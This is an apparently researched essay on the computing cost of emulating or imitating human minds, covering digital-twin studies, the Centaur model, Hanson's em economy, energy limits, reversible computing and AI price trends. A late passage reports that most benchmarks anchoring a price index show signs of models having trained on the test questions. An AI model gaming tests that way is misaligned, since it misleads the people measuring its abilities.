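A digital twin is a model meant to answer as one particular person. Park and colleagues tested for several faults that Peng and colleagues had reported in digital twins. One was that models given only demographic facts don't really distinguish individuals. Park and colleagues compared each simulation with the person and with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. The demographic simulation agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person only 61% of the time. Adding the interview and survey data reduced agreement with the generic simulation to 64% and raised agreement with the person to 73%.

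Peng and colleagues had also found that twins lean towards stereotypes. In the replication, simulations based on a self-written paragraph matched a prediction from the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party nearly 16 percentage points more often than they matched the person. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the person more often than the prediction, but by less than 4 points. The simulated answers also varied less across the population than real ones did, only 70% as much with demographic facts and 87% as much with the richer data.

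These results support the idea that a small part specific to one person can move a shared model away from the average. They also give some sense of how strongly the model tends toward the average, since the tendency was still visible after a two-hour interview and a long questionnaire.

### Centaur and its critics

Another approach is to train the shared part on human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. They used 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, all rewritten as text. Training left the original model unchanged and adjusted only about 105 million added numbers, 0.15% as many as the original model has. At two bytes each, these take up roughly 200 megabytes, which happens to be close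 to Landauer's estimate of a lifetime's memories. But they describe people in general, and Centaur adapts to an individual only by reading that person's earlier choices in the same experiment.

The researchers tested Centaur on the tenth of participants they had kept out of training. It typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models, after converting from log-likelihoods. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than Llama in tasks it had not been trained on, including a set of logic problems.

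Predicting a person's next choice from their real history is easier than simulating many choices in a row, because the model's mistakes don't carry forward into later predictions. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran Centaur on its own, using its earlier choices as the history for later ones. On a task of choosing between two options with uncertain rewards, it scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8. On another task, its simulated choices showed the same mixture of learning styles as the human population. This suggests Centaur can simulate believable participants, but a stand-in for one person would need to reproduce that person's own style.

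Critics doubt that Centaur gets its results the way people do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered its inputs to test whether it understood the tasks or exploited superficial statistical cues. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they argue that it doesn't rely on the meaning of the questions. If so, it could fail in new situations that lack the superficial cues it learned, even when their meaning is familiar, and a record of past behaviour helps least in those situations. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, compared Centaur with plain Llama and with specialised models, both at predicting people's choices and at generating its own, and concluded, as the title suggests, that it falls short of being an AlphaFold for the mind.

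Other critics complained that Centaur can recall too many digits and respond at superhuman speed, according to an article in Science (2025). This is a problem for a stand-in, which has to forget what the person would forget.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic objection that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could be fitted to data unrelated to minds. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that behaviour alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. Binz and colleagues have a partial reply, because training Centaur only on choices also made its internal signals better at predicting brain scans. Whether such an imitation would have any experiences is a separate question.

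Whatever its faults, Centaur shows how little computation imitation can take. A language model performs about two operations per adjustable number for each word or piece of a word it produces, so Centaur needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per piece. At a normal speaking pace of three or four pieces a second, that is about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, roughly 600,000 times less than the event-driven simulation of a brain. That computation produces only a stream of text, with no senses, body or silent thought.

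### Months and years

None of these tests followed a person for long. Centaur predicts choices within one experiment. Park and colleagues' longest interval was two weeks, and they treated changes in a person's answers over that time as noise, which was sensible for their purpose. Over ten years, much of a stand-in's task is to change as the person would. Someone might lose their faith, learn Portuguese or forgive a brother. A model that always gave the person's present answers would miss such changes, even though it would do well on a two-week test.

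The LessWrong memo's author guesses that a student model could learn the next few seconds of a person's responses at a cost that is "not huge relative to the initial cost of creating the emulation". He puts that initial cost in the billions of dollars, so the training could still be expensive. He is much less confident that anyone could distil how a person's thoughts, memories and beliefs change over months or years, and says he couldn't put useful limits on how far distillation might go.

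Long-term change is difficult for the student to learn because the training data has to include it. Suppose an emulated person has a 10% chance of leaving their religion within five years. To estimate that chance to within about three percentage points, engineers would need about a hundred runs of five years each, or 500 years of the teacher's life, just to check the student on one belief in one set of circumstances.

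In spike-level distillation, the emulation shows how each synapse changes from moment to moment, so a student model might learn the rules governing those changes from many short stretches and then apply them for years. But some changes unfold over days or weeks, and small errors in the rules accumulate, so a student could pass every hour-long test and still become a different person within a year. The memo compares the effect of slightly wrong rules to long-term drug use, which leaves a person recognisable but with altered learning, emotions and personality.

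Training also has to save more computation than it uses. A student that needs a thousandth of the teacher's computation saves almost all of that computation for every year it runs. If training took 500 years of teacher time, the student would have to run for about 500 years to make up for it, before counting the computation used to train the student itself. That would be worthwhile for somebody who will run for ten thousand years, but not for one more natural lifespan. Learning the common patterns of human change once, in the shared model, would spread much of the computation over everybody.

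### What the teacher lives through

If an emulation has experiences, somebody lives through the 500 years in that example to produce the training data. The memo raises this as a moral problem in its own right. Each run ends when the engineers stop it, and the memories that copy formed during the run survive only to the extent that the student has learned them.

The kinds of experience used in training matter as well as the amount. A student model is least reliable in situations missing from its training, so engineers who wanted a faithful one would have reason to include illness, humiliation, danger and bereavement. They could put the emulated person through the same funeral a thousand times with small variations, and the person would experience each one as if it were the only one.

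Some methods would reduce the suffering involved in producing training data. Training on isolated brain regions with artificial input does not require a complete person, although nobody can be sure that a large piece of brain running alone feels nothing. Recordings of events the biological person has already lived through add no new suffering, but they cover only what happened to that person. A model shared across people could learn about grief from those who have already grieved, but it would supply a typical person's grief if the particular person's own grief was unknown.

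## Speed, hardware and price in the emulation economy

The savings described so far reduce the number of operations needed to run a mind. The price also depends on what each operation costs and how fast the buyer wants the mind to run. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) examines both questions at length. It imagines an economy staffed by brain emulations, which he calls ems. In this economy, firms scan a small number of people, copy the best workers many times and rent computers to run the copies.

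### Cost and speed

Hanson claims that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. He reasons that the brain has billions of slow neurons working in parallel, so engineers can spread them over more processors, and each processor then finishes its share of a simulated moment sooner. Doubling the number of processors doubles both the speed and the rent.

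If he is right, speed doesn't change the price of an hour of experience. The LessWrong memo's central estimate is 20,000 H100 chips to run one person in real time, and it assumes that a chip rents for $2 an hour. The table shows what follows if cost is exactly proportional to speed.

| Speed | Chips | Clock time per subjective hour | Cost per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 20,000 | 1 hour | $40,000 |
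| 1,000 times faster | 20 million | 3.6 seconds | $40,000 |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 20 billion | 3.6 milliseconds | $40,000 |

An em at a thousand times human speed, which Hanson calls a kilo-em, would live through a subjective year in less than nine hours. That year would cost about $350 million to simulate, the same as at human speed.

In the book's chapter *Scales*, Hanson estimates the "top cheap" speed, the highest speed at which an emulation's cost still rises only in proportion to its speed. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second and circuit boards at about half the speed of light, so signal delays alone would allow a speedup of between one million and 300 million. Computing the neuron's response also takes time. A real neuron needs at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits he cites switch in one and a half trillionths of a second. A program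 that needed 10,000 of those switching times to compute each firing decision would run about a million times faster than the brain. Hanson says the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling are expensive. In a conference talk four years earlier, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) put the limit at ten million times brain speed.

The million-fold figure is on the high side, because each clock cycle in a working processor has to leave time for a chain of switches to flip one after another. Ordinary processors run at around 3 billion cycles a second, so ten thousand cycles take 3.3 microseconds, which would make the em about 6,000 times faster than a person.

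### Why anyone would pay for speed

Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks. If it doubled monthly, a team of human-speed ems that spent a year on a project would deliver it to an economy about 4,000 times larger than when they started. Ems running 1,000 times faster would deliver it the same day. When two groups race to write the same software, Hanson expects both to run as fast as the hardware allows, spend a great deal and finish almost at once.

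Speed also makes firms easier to run. In a firm of 341 people where every boss has four subordinates, the top three layers contain 21 bosses, who spend much of their time in meetings with each other. Hanson would replace them with one em running 21 times faster.

Fast ems also tend to need expensive land. People can hold a virtual meeting across the Earth without noticing the delay, but Hanson calculates that ems running 256 times faster must be within about 60 kilometres of each other to do the same, and those running 1,000 times faster within 15. He therefore expects faster ems to crowd into city centres, where space costs more, although he thinks the very fastest will often be on the outskirts. Even if hardware costs were proportional to speed, a subjective hour in the centre would cost somewhat more than one elsewhere.

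### Slow ems and the cost of memory

An em needs about the same amount of memory at any speed. If running at human speed costs r for each clock hour and storing the brain's state costs m, then an em at speed s costs

r × s + m per clock hour, or r + m/s per subjective hour.

Slowing an em down cuts the bill for keeping it but raises the price of each hour it experiences. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains how Hanson estimated the speed of the slowest ems. Halving the speed nearly halves the bill when computing is the main expense, but saves almost nothing when memory is. The slowest speed worth using is therefore about where the two costs are equal. From the hardware prices of the time and estimates of the brain's capacity, Hanson put this at a ten-billionth of human speed, at which an em would experience about a year in the time since the Big Bang. His range ran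 from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed.

With the memo's numbers, the limit comes much sooner. Its 20,000 chips mainly hold the brain's state, so running an em at a thousandth of human speed on the same chips would cost $40 million per subjective hour. A sensible owner would keep the state on disks and load it onto chips for short bursts. At $20 a terabyte, disks for two petabytes would cost $40,000, the same as one subjective hour at human speed. Spread over five years, that is about 90 cents an hour, which equals the computing bill at roughly 1/44,000 of human speed. At that speed, the em would cost about $16,000 a year in total and experience about 12 subjective minutes a year.

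### Limits on going faster

Hanson's proportion between speed and price depends on adding processors rather than running each one faster. A higher clock speed usually needs a higher voltage, and the energy each switch uses grows with the square of the voltage. If a chip needed 1.4 times the voltage to run 1.5 times as fast, it would use about twice the energy per operation.

Adding processors has limits too, because some steps can't start until others finish. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the speedup from n processors when a fraction f of the work has to run in sequence:

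speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/n).

If a thousandth of the work is sequential, a thousand processors give a speedup of only 500, so each subjective hour costs twice as much as on one processor. No number of processors could raise the speedup above 1,000. A million-fold speedup at Hanson's price would need a sequential share well below one in a million.

Brain simulations have a sequential step because neurons depend on each other's spikes. In the design the memo assumes, all the chips exchange spikes after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At five times real time, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds. Each chip takes about 11 microseconds to update its 4.3 million neurons, which leaves 9 for everything else. At ten times real time, a step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, less than the update alone takes. At a hundred times, it would have to finish in one microsecond, about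 as long as a single message takes to cross the network and return. The memo's estimated ceiling is therefore about five times real time on current interconnects.

Up to that ceiling, running faster would make each subjective hour cheaper, because the chips would hold the brain's state for less time. At five times real time, an hour would cost $8,000 instead of $40,000. But five times looks optimistic, because a model that can learn needs about 9,000 H100s for its arithmetic in real time, so 20,000 chips would run it at little more than twice real time. Reading and writing scattered synapses might take all 20,000 chips just to run in real time.

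The ceiling is a weaker argument against Hanson, since different engineering could raise it. Using more chips would leave each with fewer neurons to update. Spikes take a millisecond or more to travel between distant parts of a real brain, so chips that simulate distant regions could exchange spikes once per simulated millisecond instead of ten times. With a round trip of one microsecond, that would allow a speedup approaching 1,000.

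A millionfold speedup is much harder. A simulated millisecond would last one nanosecond. A signal at half the speed of light travels 15 centimetres in that time, so the computer would have to be about as small as a brain. With present chips it would also draw 14 terawatts, more than half the power humanity uses.

### Wages and tweaks

Hanson assumes that engineers can make limited adjustments, which he calls tweaks, but can't usefully reorganise ems, because brains are complex and nobody will understand them well when the first ems arrive. In his 2012 talk he treated each em as a sealed box. Nobody could combine parts of two ems, merge copies whose experiences had diverged, or extract the part that makes music. He presented this as a simplification for an early period and said later eras might differ.

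The assumption allows savings from better hardware and from software that runs the same neurons with fewer operations. It rules out much of what functional equivalents and distillation would require, because both replace the brain's organisation with something else. Bayesian Investor (2016), reviewing the book, considered the assumption one of its least certain. On a futurist mailing list, another critic argued that the brain is modular and that em engineers, able to inspect every cell, could keep a person's important memories and discard the "cruft". Hanson, in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, called this wishful thinking, arguing that nothing showed the brain to be more modular than ordinary software, which is hard to take apart.

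Hanson's timetable makes the assumption harder to defend. He expects the em era to last a year or two, but a kilo-em lives a thousand subjective years in each calendar year, with unlimited copies to experiment on. For the assumption to hold, many generations of very able researchers would have to study their own brains and learn little of practical use. A superintelligence that already understood brains would remove his reason for the assumption.

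Competition would give em employers a strong motive to cut costs. Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities once firms have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful tweaks. If that cost were $10 per subjective hour and the wage were $20, a firm that found a way to run an equally good worker for $1 could charge $5 and take all the business. Hanson also expects cheap em labour to change programming, because programmers could focus on making software fast instead of easy to write.

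These incentives favour cheap workers, and employers would care about fidelity to the original person only where it affected the work. An AI that kept people for their own sake would not lose out to competitors by running a more faithful but more expensive version, though it would give up whatever else it could have done with the hardware.

Emulation is currently far too expensive for such an economy. The memo compares $40,000 an hour for an em running in real time with about $200 for a senior human professional. The em would have to become 200 times cheaper to be worth hiring, and even then purpose-built AI might do the job for less.

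### Spurs

Ems need sleep and leisure, and an employer who runs an em all day pays for hardware during those hours too. Hanson expects ems to avoid this expense by making short-lived copies, which he calls spurs. A rested em copies itself at the start of the working day. The copy does a task that often takes a subjective hour, then ends or retires to a very slow speed. Hanson claims spurs reduce costs by a factor of two or three, and expects them to do most of the work in the em economy.

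His factor matches what the length of a working day implies. An em that works 12 hours out of 24 must run for two hours per hour of work, and one that works 8 must run for three, while a spur runs for only one. The employer loses whatever the worker would have learned from the task, because the spur's memories are lost when it ends.

In the 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who makes a thousand copies each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor enjoys the rest of the day and remembers a life of two-hour working days. Yet each day the copies together spend 2,000 hours working and 22 on everything else.

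Spurs don't reduce the computation needed per subjective hour. They save money by leaving out the hours when an em isn't working, which helps an employer but not someone who wants to give a person a full life. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as a death.

### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, doubted that ems would resemble ordinary people. In a review on the economics site Econlib, he noted that firms would copy only a tiny hand-picked group and asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Because Hanson bases his predictions about ems on how people in general behave, Caplan concluded that most of the book's details were roughly the opposite of what would happen. He also asked why owners wouldn't threaten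 ems with pain or death to make them work.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and that historians still understand them by analogy with people today. He argued that threats of pain help only with routine physical work, and that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not motivated by torture.

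Caplan then checked 23 quotations from randomly chosen pages and judged the book 80% wrong. In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set four of them aside and counted 12 real disagreements among the other 19, six of which came from Caplan's view that ems would be robot-like. Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. After reading the literature on slavery, he wrote in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Debate Status* that he still found no support for Caplan's view. Caplan answered that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the conditions in which the copies woke, with no moral or legal barrier.

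Hanson's evidence comes from people who can resign, so it doesn't show what owners with complete control would choose. Caplan offered an argument about incentives but no evidence that docile workers do skilled jobs better. Their dispute has little effect on the cost of running a mind, because a docile brain takes as much computation per second as a rebellious one. A docile em might accept less leisure, but that saves no more than spurs already do.

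### Twenty watts and fourteen megawatts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Each H100 can draw 700 watts, so 20,000 of them can draw 14 megawatts, 700,000 times as much as the brain, before counting cooling and networking. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, 14 megawatts costs about $1,100 an hour, less than 3% of the $40,000 rent. Energy would become the main expense only if chips became far cheaper.

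Like the brain, neuromorphic chips save energy by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it and doing most of their work only when a spike arrives. Intel's engineers measured about 24 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per synaptic event on their first Loihi chip in 2018. If 170 trillion synapses each received one spike a second, those events would use about 4 kilowatts, 200 times the brain's power. That excludes the power needed to update the neurons, move spikes between chips and keep the memory powered.

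Estimates based on a complete machine are much higher. Intel announced Hala Point in 2024. It has 1,152 second-generation Loihi chips, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. About 75 of these machines would hold as many neurons as a human brain, but holding as many synapses would take more than 1,300. Those 1,300 machines could draw up to 3.5 megawatts, a quarter of the power of the H100s. They would draw less at the brain's low firing rates, but their synapses are also much simpler than the baseline's. Memory limits these chips too, so they don't yet make an emulation thousands of times cheaper.

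### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. The physicist Rolf Landauer (not the Landauer who estimated human memory) showed that erasing one bit releases at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A device that used 20 watts could therefore erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second.

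The event-driven baseline needs 3.1 × 10^17 operations a second. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, a machine at the Landauer limit would run the simulation on about one watt. Current chips would need 14 megawatts, so the limit allows power use to fall by a factor of more than ten million.

Silicon computing gets nowhere near the Landauer limit, according to Scientific American's *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits*. A reliable switch needs considerably more energy than the minimum, because otherwise random heat would flip it, and moving bits along wires also produces heat. The online essay *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* responds to a writer who considers optical links too bulky for short distances inside a chip and superconducting wires impractical. It argues that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid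 nitrogen, about 77 kelvin, so a builder willing to cool the machine could use them. At that temperature, even a perfect refrigerator uses about three joules to remove each joule of heat, so a cold computer can avoid resistance in its wires but can't beat the Landauer limit set by its warm surroundings.

### Reversible computing

The limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that erased almost nothing could use less energy. An ordinary computer that adds 3 and 5 keeps the 8 and erases the inputs. The magazine Works in Progress describes an alternative that Charles Bennett proposed in 1973. The computer keeps a record of every step, copies the answer, and then runs the computation backwards, which returns it to its starting state by undoing the record instead of erasing it.

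Reversible computing suits a calculation with a clear end better than a mind that keeps living. In *Reversible Agents* (1992), Hanson asked whether machines that see, talk and act indefinitely must waste more energy than machines that take an input and return an answer. Engineers could run an em forward for a while, copy its new brain state and then reverse the computation. Each stretch would take about twice the operations, and the machine would have to store a record of it until the reversal. Erasing an old state of two petabytes at the end would take only about 5 × 10^−5 joules at the Landauer limit. Conversations are harder to reverse, because a message becomes part of the receiving mind's history. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems who interact to coordinate so that they reverse their messages to each other later.

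Reversible hardware also saves more energy the slower it runs. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, worked out the cheapest speed. Suppose each processor costs p per hour to rent, and its energy and cooling cost q times the square of its speed s. Each unit of computing then costs

p/s + q × s.

Running an emulation more slowly raises the hardware rent per operation, and running it faster raises the energy used per operation. If rent costs p/s per operation at speed s, and energy and cooling cost qs, the total is lowest at s = √(p/q). The total is then 2√(pq), half for hardware and half for energy and cooling.

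The price of computing falls only with the square root of the price of processors. If processors became 100 times cheaper, computing would become only 10 times cheaper, because owners would use the saving to run more processors, each ten times slower.

The formula also qualifies Hanson's claim about em speed. Engineers can speed up an em at no extra cost per subjective hour as long as they can spread the work across more slow processors. Once the work can't be divided further, they have to run each processor faster. At twice the cheapest speed, each operation costs 25% more, and at ten times the cheapest speed it costs about five times as much. If memory were cheap, an hour of experience would cost least for a mind running slowly enough to use very slow hardware.

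In *A Future Of Pipes*, Hanson predicted that ordinary chips would reach the minimum energy needed to erase a bit around 2035, after which only reversible designs could reduce energy use further. He expects ems on such hardware to use much less energy than a human brain at the same speed. He doubts that cooling would limit them, because branching pipes can cool a city of computers with an overhead that grows by only a fixed amount each time the city doubles in volume.

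Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Earley calculated exactly how the heat from a reversible computer falls as it slows down, and that using more chips at lower speed saves energy overall. AI is the obvious customer because it already splits its work across many processors, and brain simulation can be split the same way. The industry is still tiny. According to First Principles, a company called Vaire had raised $4.5 million in seed funding and in 2024 hired Michael Frank, who had patented a circuit that uses a resonator to recover a reversible chip's energy. Nobody has built a reversible computer anywhere near the size needed to run a brain.

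## How far a superintelligence could cut the cost

Better hardware makes each operation cheaper, and better models reduce the number of operations a mind needs. In theory, better models could cut the computing for one person from 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s to 10^15, or even 10^13. But these two lower figures estimate the computing needed for a brain's abilities, and a program running at those speeds might not reproduce any particular person.

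### The combined estimate

| Model | FLOP/s for one person | Saving | H100s for the arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-compartment neurons, every synapse updated at every step | 1.4 × 10^19 | none | 209,000 |
| The same model, with synapses updated only when a spike arrives | about 3 × 10^17 | about 40-fold | 4,600 |
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10^15 | 14,000-fold | 15 |
| The low end of Carlsmith's range | 10^13 | 1.4 million-fold | 0.15 |

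Running all eight billion living people in real time would take about 10^29 FLOP/s with the baseline model, 8 × 10^24 at Carlsmith's central estimate and 8 × 10^22 at his low end.

The 40-fold saving is the safest, because skipping idle synapses leaves the model unchanged. The 14,000-fold saving is just about possible when simulating a particular person. A model with Izhikevich neurons and one fixed weight for each of 170 trillion synapses would need an estimated 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. But it would lack dendritic processing, short-term synaptic changes and the ability to learn, and adding any of these would increase the computation needed.

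The 1.4 million-fold saving in computation rules out simulating every synapse. Delivering a spike takes at least one addition, so at 10^13 FLOP/s each of the 170 trillion synapses could receive a spike only once every 17 seconds. The lowest average rate Carlsmith considers is higher, at one spike every ten seconds. A model this small would have to replace whole brain regions with simpler models or imitate the person's behavior without simulating the brain, and nobody has done either for any animal.

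Carlsmith presents his figures as amounts of computing that are probably enough. He points out that none of his methods finds the minimum, since the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. Programs with human abilities may therefore exist that need less computing. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which estimates how much computing civilisations of different sizes could do, uses 10^16 FLOP/s as its "brain-equivalent". This is a unit of reference, and the paper doesn't claim that so much computing would reproduce a human mind.

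The table also leaves out memory. One person's wiring takes about two petabytes, which fills 25,000 H100s whether the arithmetic needs 4,600 of them or 15. Simplifying the neurons therefore doesn't reduce the number of H100s needed unless the wiring data shrinks too. Engineers could instead build machines with far more memory per processor, which would keep all of the person's synapses. They could also discard most of the wiring data and use a shared model with a small file for each person, but this might lose information that the synapses hold.

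The separate savings can't simply be multiplied together, because they overlap. Simplifying the neurons cuts the arithmetic 17-fold if the program has already stopped updating idle synapses, but would save only 2% if done first, because neurons account for only 2% of the work at that stage. Carlsmith's estimates count operations per spike, so his 14,000-fold saving already includes the saving from skipping idle synapses.

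The overlap is worse when one method replaces what another simplifies. Event-driven simulation, which skips idle synapses, cuts computation 44-fold, and simpler neurons and synapses cut it a further 240-fold. Centaur, the language model trained on people's choices, needs about 600,000 times less computation than the event-driven simulation. The 240-fold saving doesn't apply to Centaur, which has no simulated neurons or synapses, so it would be wrong to multiply all three savings and put a human mind at about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, far less than a phone provides. Cheaper operations would multiply any of these savings, provided that memory gets cheaper too.

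### What more intelligence could add

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting complete data on structure, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies to find out which biological details an emulation needs. A superintelligence could do much of the work of identifying those details in software, by starting with a simulation more detailed than necessary, removing one feature, and checking whether the behaviour changes by more than the brain's own noise.

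Tests have to remove features in combination as well as one at a time, because if two mechanisms can cover for each other, each might look unnecessary while the other is present. With 100 candidate features there are 100 single removals, 4,950 pairs and about 10^30 combinations in all. No computer could test them all, so a superintelligence would help mostly by guessing which ones to test.

A superintelligence could also derive simple rules from detailed simulations, especially for learning, where neuroscientists know least. The LessWrong memo that supplied the earlier chip counts compares two ways of finding out how a neuron changes with experience. Growing a neuron in a dish, stimulating it and reading out its molecules costs perhaps $30 to $100, but the readout destroys the cell, so each neuron can be measured at only one moment. A molecular simulation records every molecule over time,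 but at present it would cost $20,000 to $2 million per measurement, because a useful one has to cover minutes or hours of chemistry.

A better scientist would need fewer measurements with either method. It could also write faster simulation software, but neurons in a dish would still take one to three months to mature. The simulation would also depend on laboratory measurements of how quickly the molecules react. If the brain lacks scale separation, there are no simple rules to find, and a superintelligence would have to use the detailed model.

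Checking the result is a separate problem. ZAPBench, one of the field's most advanced benchmarks, gives a model ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and tests how well it predicts the next thirty seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest combining tests like this with tests of behaviour in a simulated body and of the response when experimenters switch particular neurons on or off. They think behaviour alone is not enough to confirm that a model works the way the brain does.

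To check a cheaper model of a person, a superintelligence could rerun the same moments in that model and in the detailed emulation, using the emulation as the reference. Measuring a 70% chance of a choice to within about one percentage point requires about 2,100 runs of each, which is easy for a one-minute conversation but would take a great deal of computing for a decade of life. A superintelligence's intelligence would help it choose the moments when the two models were most likely to differ.

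Comparing a lower-compute model with the detailed emulation also can't reveal errors in the emulation itself. Current methods of scanning a brain at the level of synapses destroy it, so the original can't be tested afterwards. If the scan missed a molecule that mattered, the two models could match perfectly and both would differ from the person.

### One-off costs and costs per person

The research would happen once, and the computation it took could be spread over all the minds that are run. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Training on that scale is worthwhile for a model that will run billions of times.

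Zanichelli and colleagues leave model fitting out of their hardware estimates because its cost varies too much to generalise. By the memo's rough estimate, 100 million laboratory measurements of how neurons change would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, which is at most $1.25 each for eight billion people. Even a trillion-dollar programme would cost $125 a person, so a superintelligence that planned to run everybody could afford a very large search for a model that is cheaper to run.

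Scanning doesn't get cheaper in this way, because every brain is different. The memo estimates that imaging one human brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and cost roughly a billion dollars if each microscope stays in use for several years. At that price, scanning everybody would cost tens of thousands of times the world's annual output. Automated factories could make scanning much cheaper, but the machines would still have to image about 1.2 litres of tissue per person at a resolution of around 15 nanometres.

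The cheaper a mind is to run, the more these costs matter. At $40,000 an hour, a billion-dollar scan costs as much as running the person for about three years. If the person needed only 15 H100s, at $30 an hour in total, the same scan would cost as much as running them for 3,800 years. Building a stand-in from interviews would avoid the scan, so an AI that cares mainly about cost would have a strong reason to choose that method, even though it uses the least information about each person.

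Some of the verification may have to be repeated for each person. An hour of the detailed emulation takes as much arithmetic as about 310 hours of a simpler model at Carlsmith's central estimate, so testing the simpler model against one year of detailed emulation takes as much arithmetic as running it for about 310 years. An AI could avoid most of this by testing a sample of people and trusting the method for everybody else. But even if all 3,000 people in a sample passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean eight million badly copied minds among eight billion people.

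### The analogy with AI efficiency

AI capabilities seem to become cheap quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined historical prices with benchmark results from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, the paper attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. If the computation needed to run a human mind also fell threefold a year, a 1.4 million-fold reduction would take about 13 years.

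Other measurements give quite different rates. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token (a word or piece of a word) at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall of about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The rates differ mainly because Zhu tracked the whole market, while the faster estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a given standard. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, and his data could not show that the price of a completed task had fallen.

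Zhu also tracked individual models and found that the list price of the same model fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all the fall in the price of a given quality came from new models that did better at a similar price. A buyer who wanted good answers could switch to a newer model, but a buyer who wanted one particular model gained very little. An AI that wants to run one particular person's mind is in the second buyer's position, because a more efficient mind with the same abilities would be somebody else. Providers don't always lower list prices when their costs fall, so the cost of running a fixed model has probably fallen by more than 7% a year.

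Benchmark scores also measure very little of what a model is. Two models that each answer 80% of the questions correctly can disagree on as many as 40% of them, because they may get different questions wrong. The threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured includes better training data and distillation, as well as techniques that do the same calculation with less work. Only those techniques correspond to running the same mind with less computation.

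Zhu also examined the ten benchmarks that anchor his quality scale. He could run one check on nine of them, and six showed a pattern consistent with models having trained on the questions. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but under some of his methods it greatly reduced the measured fall in price. Tests of distilled people could have the same problem, because a student model that had trained on the conversations later used to test it would pass without being any closer to the person.

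### Competition from purpose-built AI

At $40,000 an hour, nobody would employ an emulated person if an ordinary AI could do the job. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on long computer tasks, which took an average of 94 minutes and cost about $48 each. Running an emulation for 94 minutes would cost about $63,000. The agents often failed, and the cost per solved task ranged from $19 for the cheapest model to $838 for GPT-6 Astra, which is still about 75 times less than the cost of the emulation. According to Redwood Research, on the longest tasks that frontier models can complete with a 50% success rate, they cost roughly 3% as much as a human.

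Prices for frontier AI models are rising because stronger models are larger and use more computation on each problem. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the increase at three- to eighteenfold a year. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that current training methods make these high costs persist. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

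With 15 H100s, emulating 94 minutes of a person's time would cost about $47, almost exactly what the agents cost today. But any emulation that can do a job is a program that does the job, so the cheapest program for the job can't cost more than the cheapest emulation. It would almost certainly cost less, because the emulation also has to reproduce childhood memories and a way of walking that the job doesn't need. A superintelligence able to compress a person a thousandfold could surely also build a worker without them.

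That leaves work in which the human is part of what the buyer wants, such as keeping a widow company as her late husband or deciding how he would have wanted to spend his money. Apart from such work, an AI would have reason to run human minds only if it wanted the people themselves or needed to know how they would behave.

### Purposes and the fidelity each one needs

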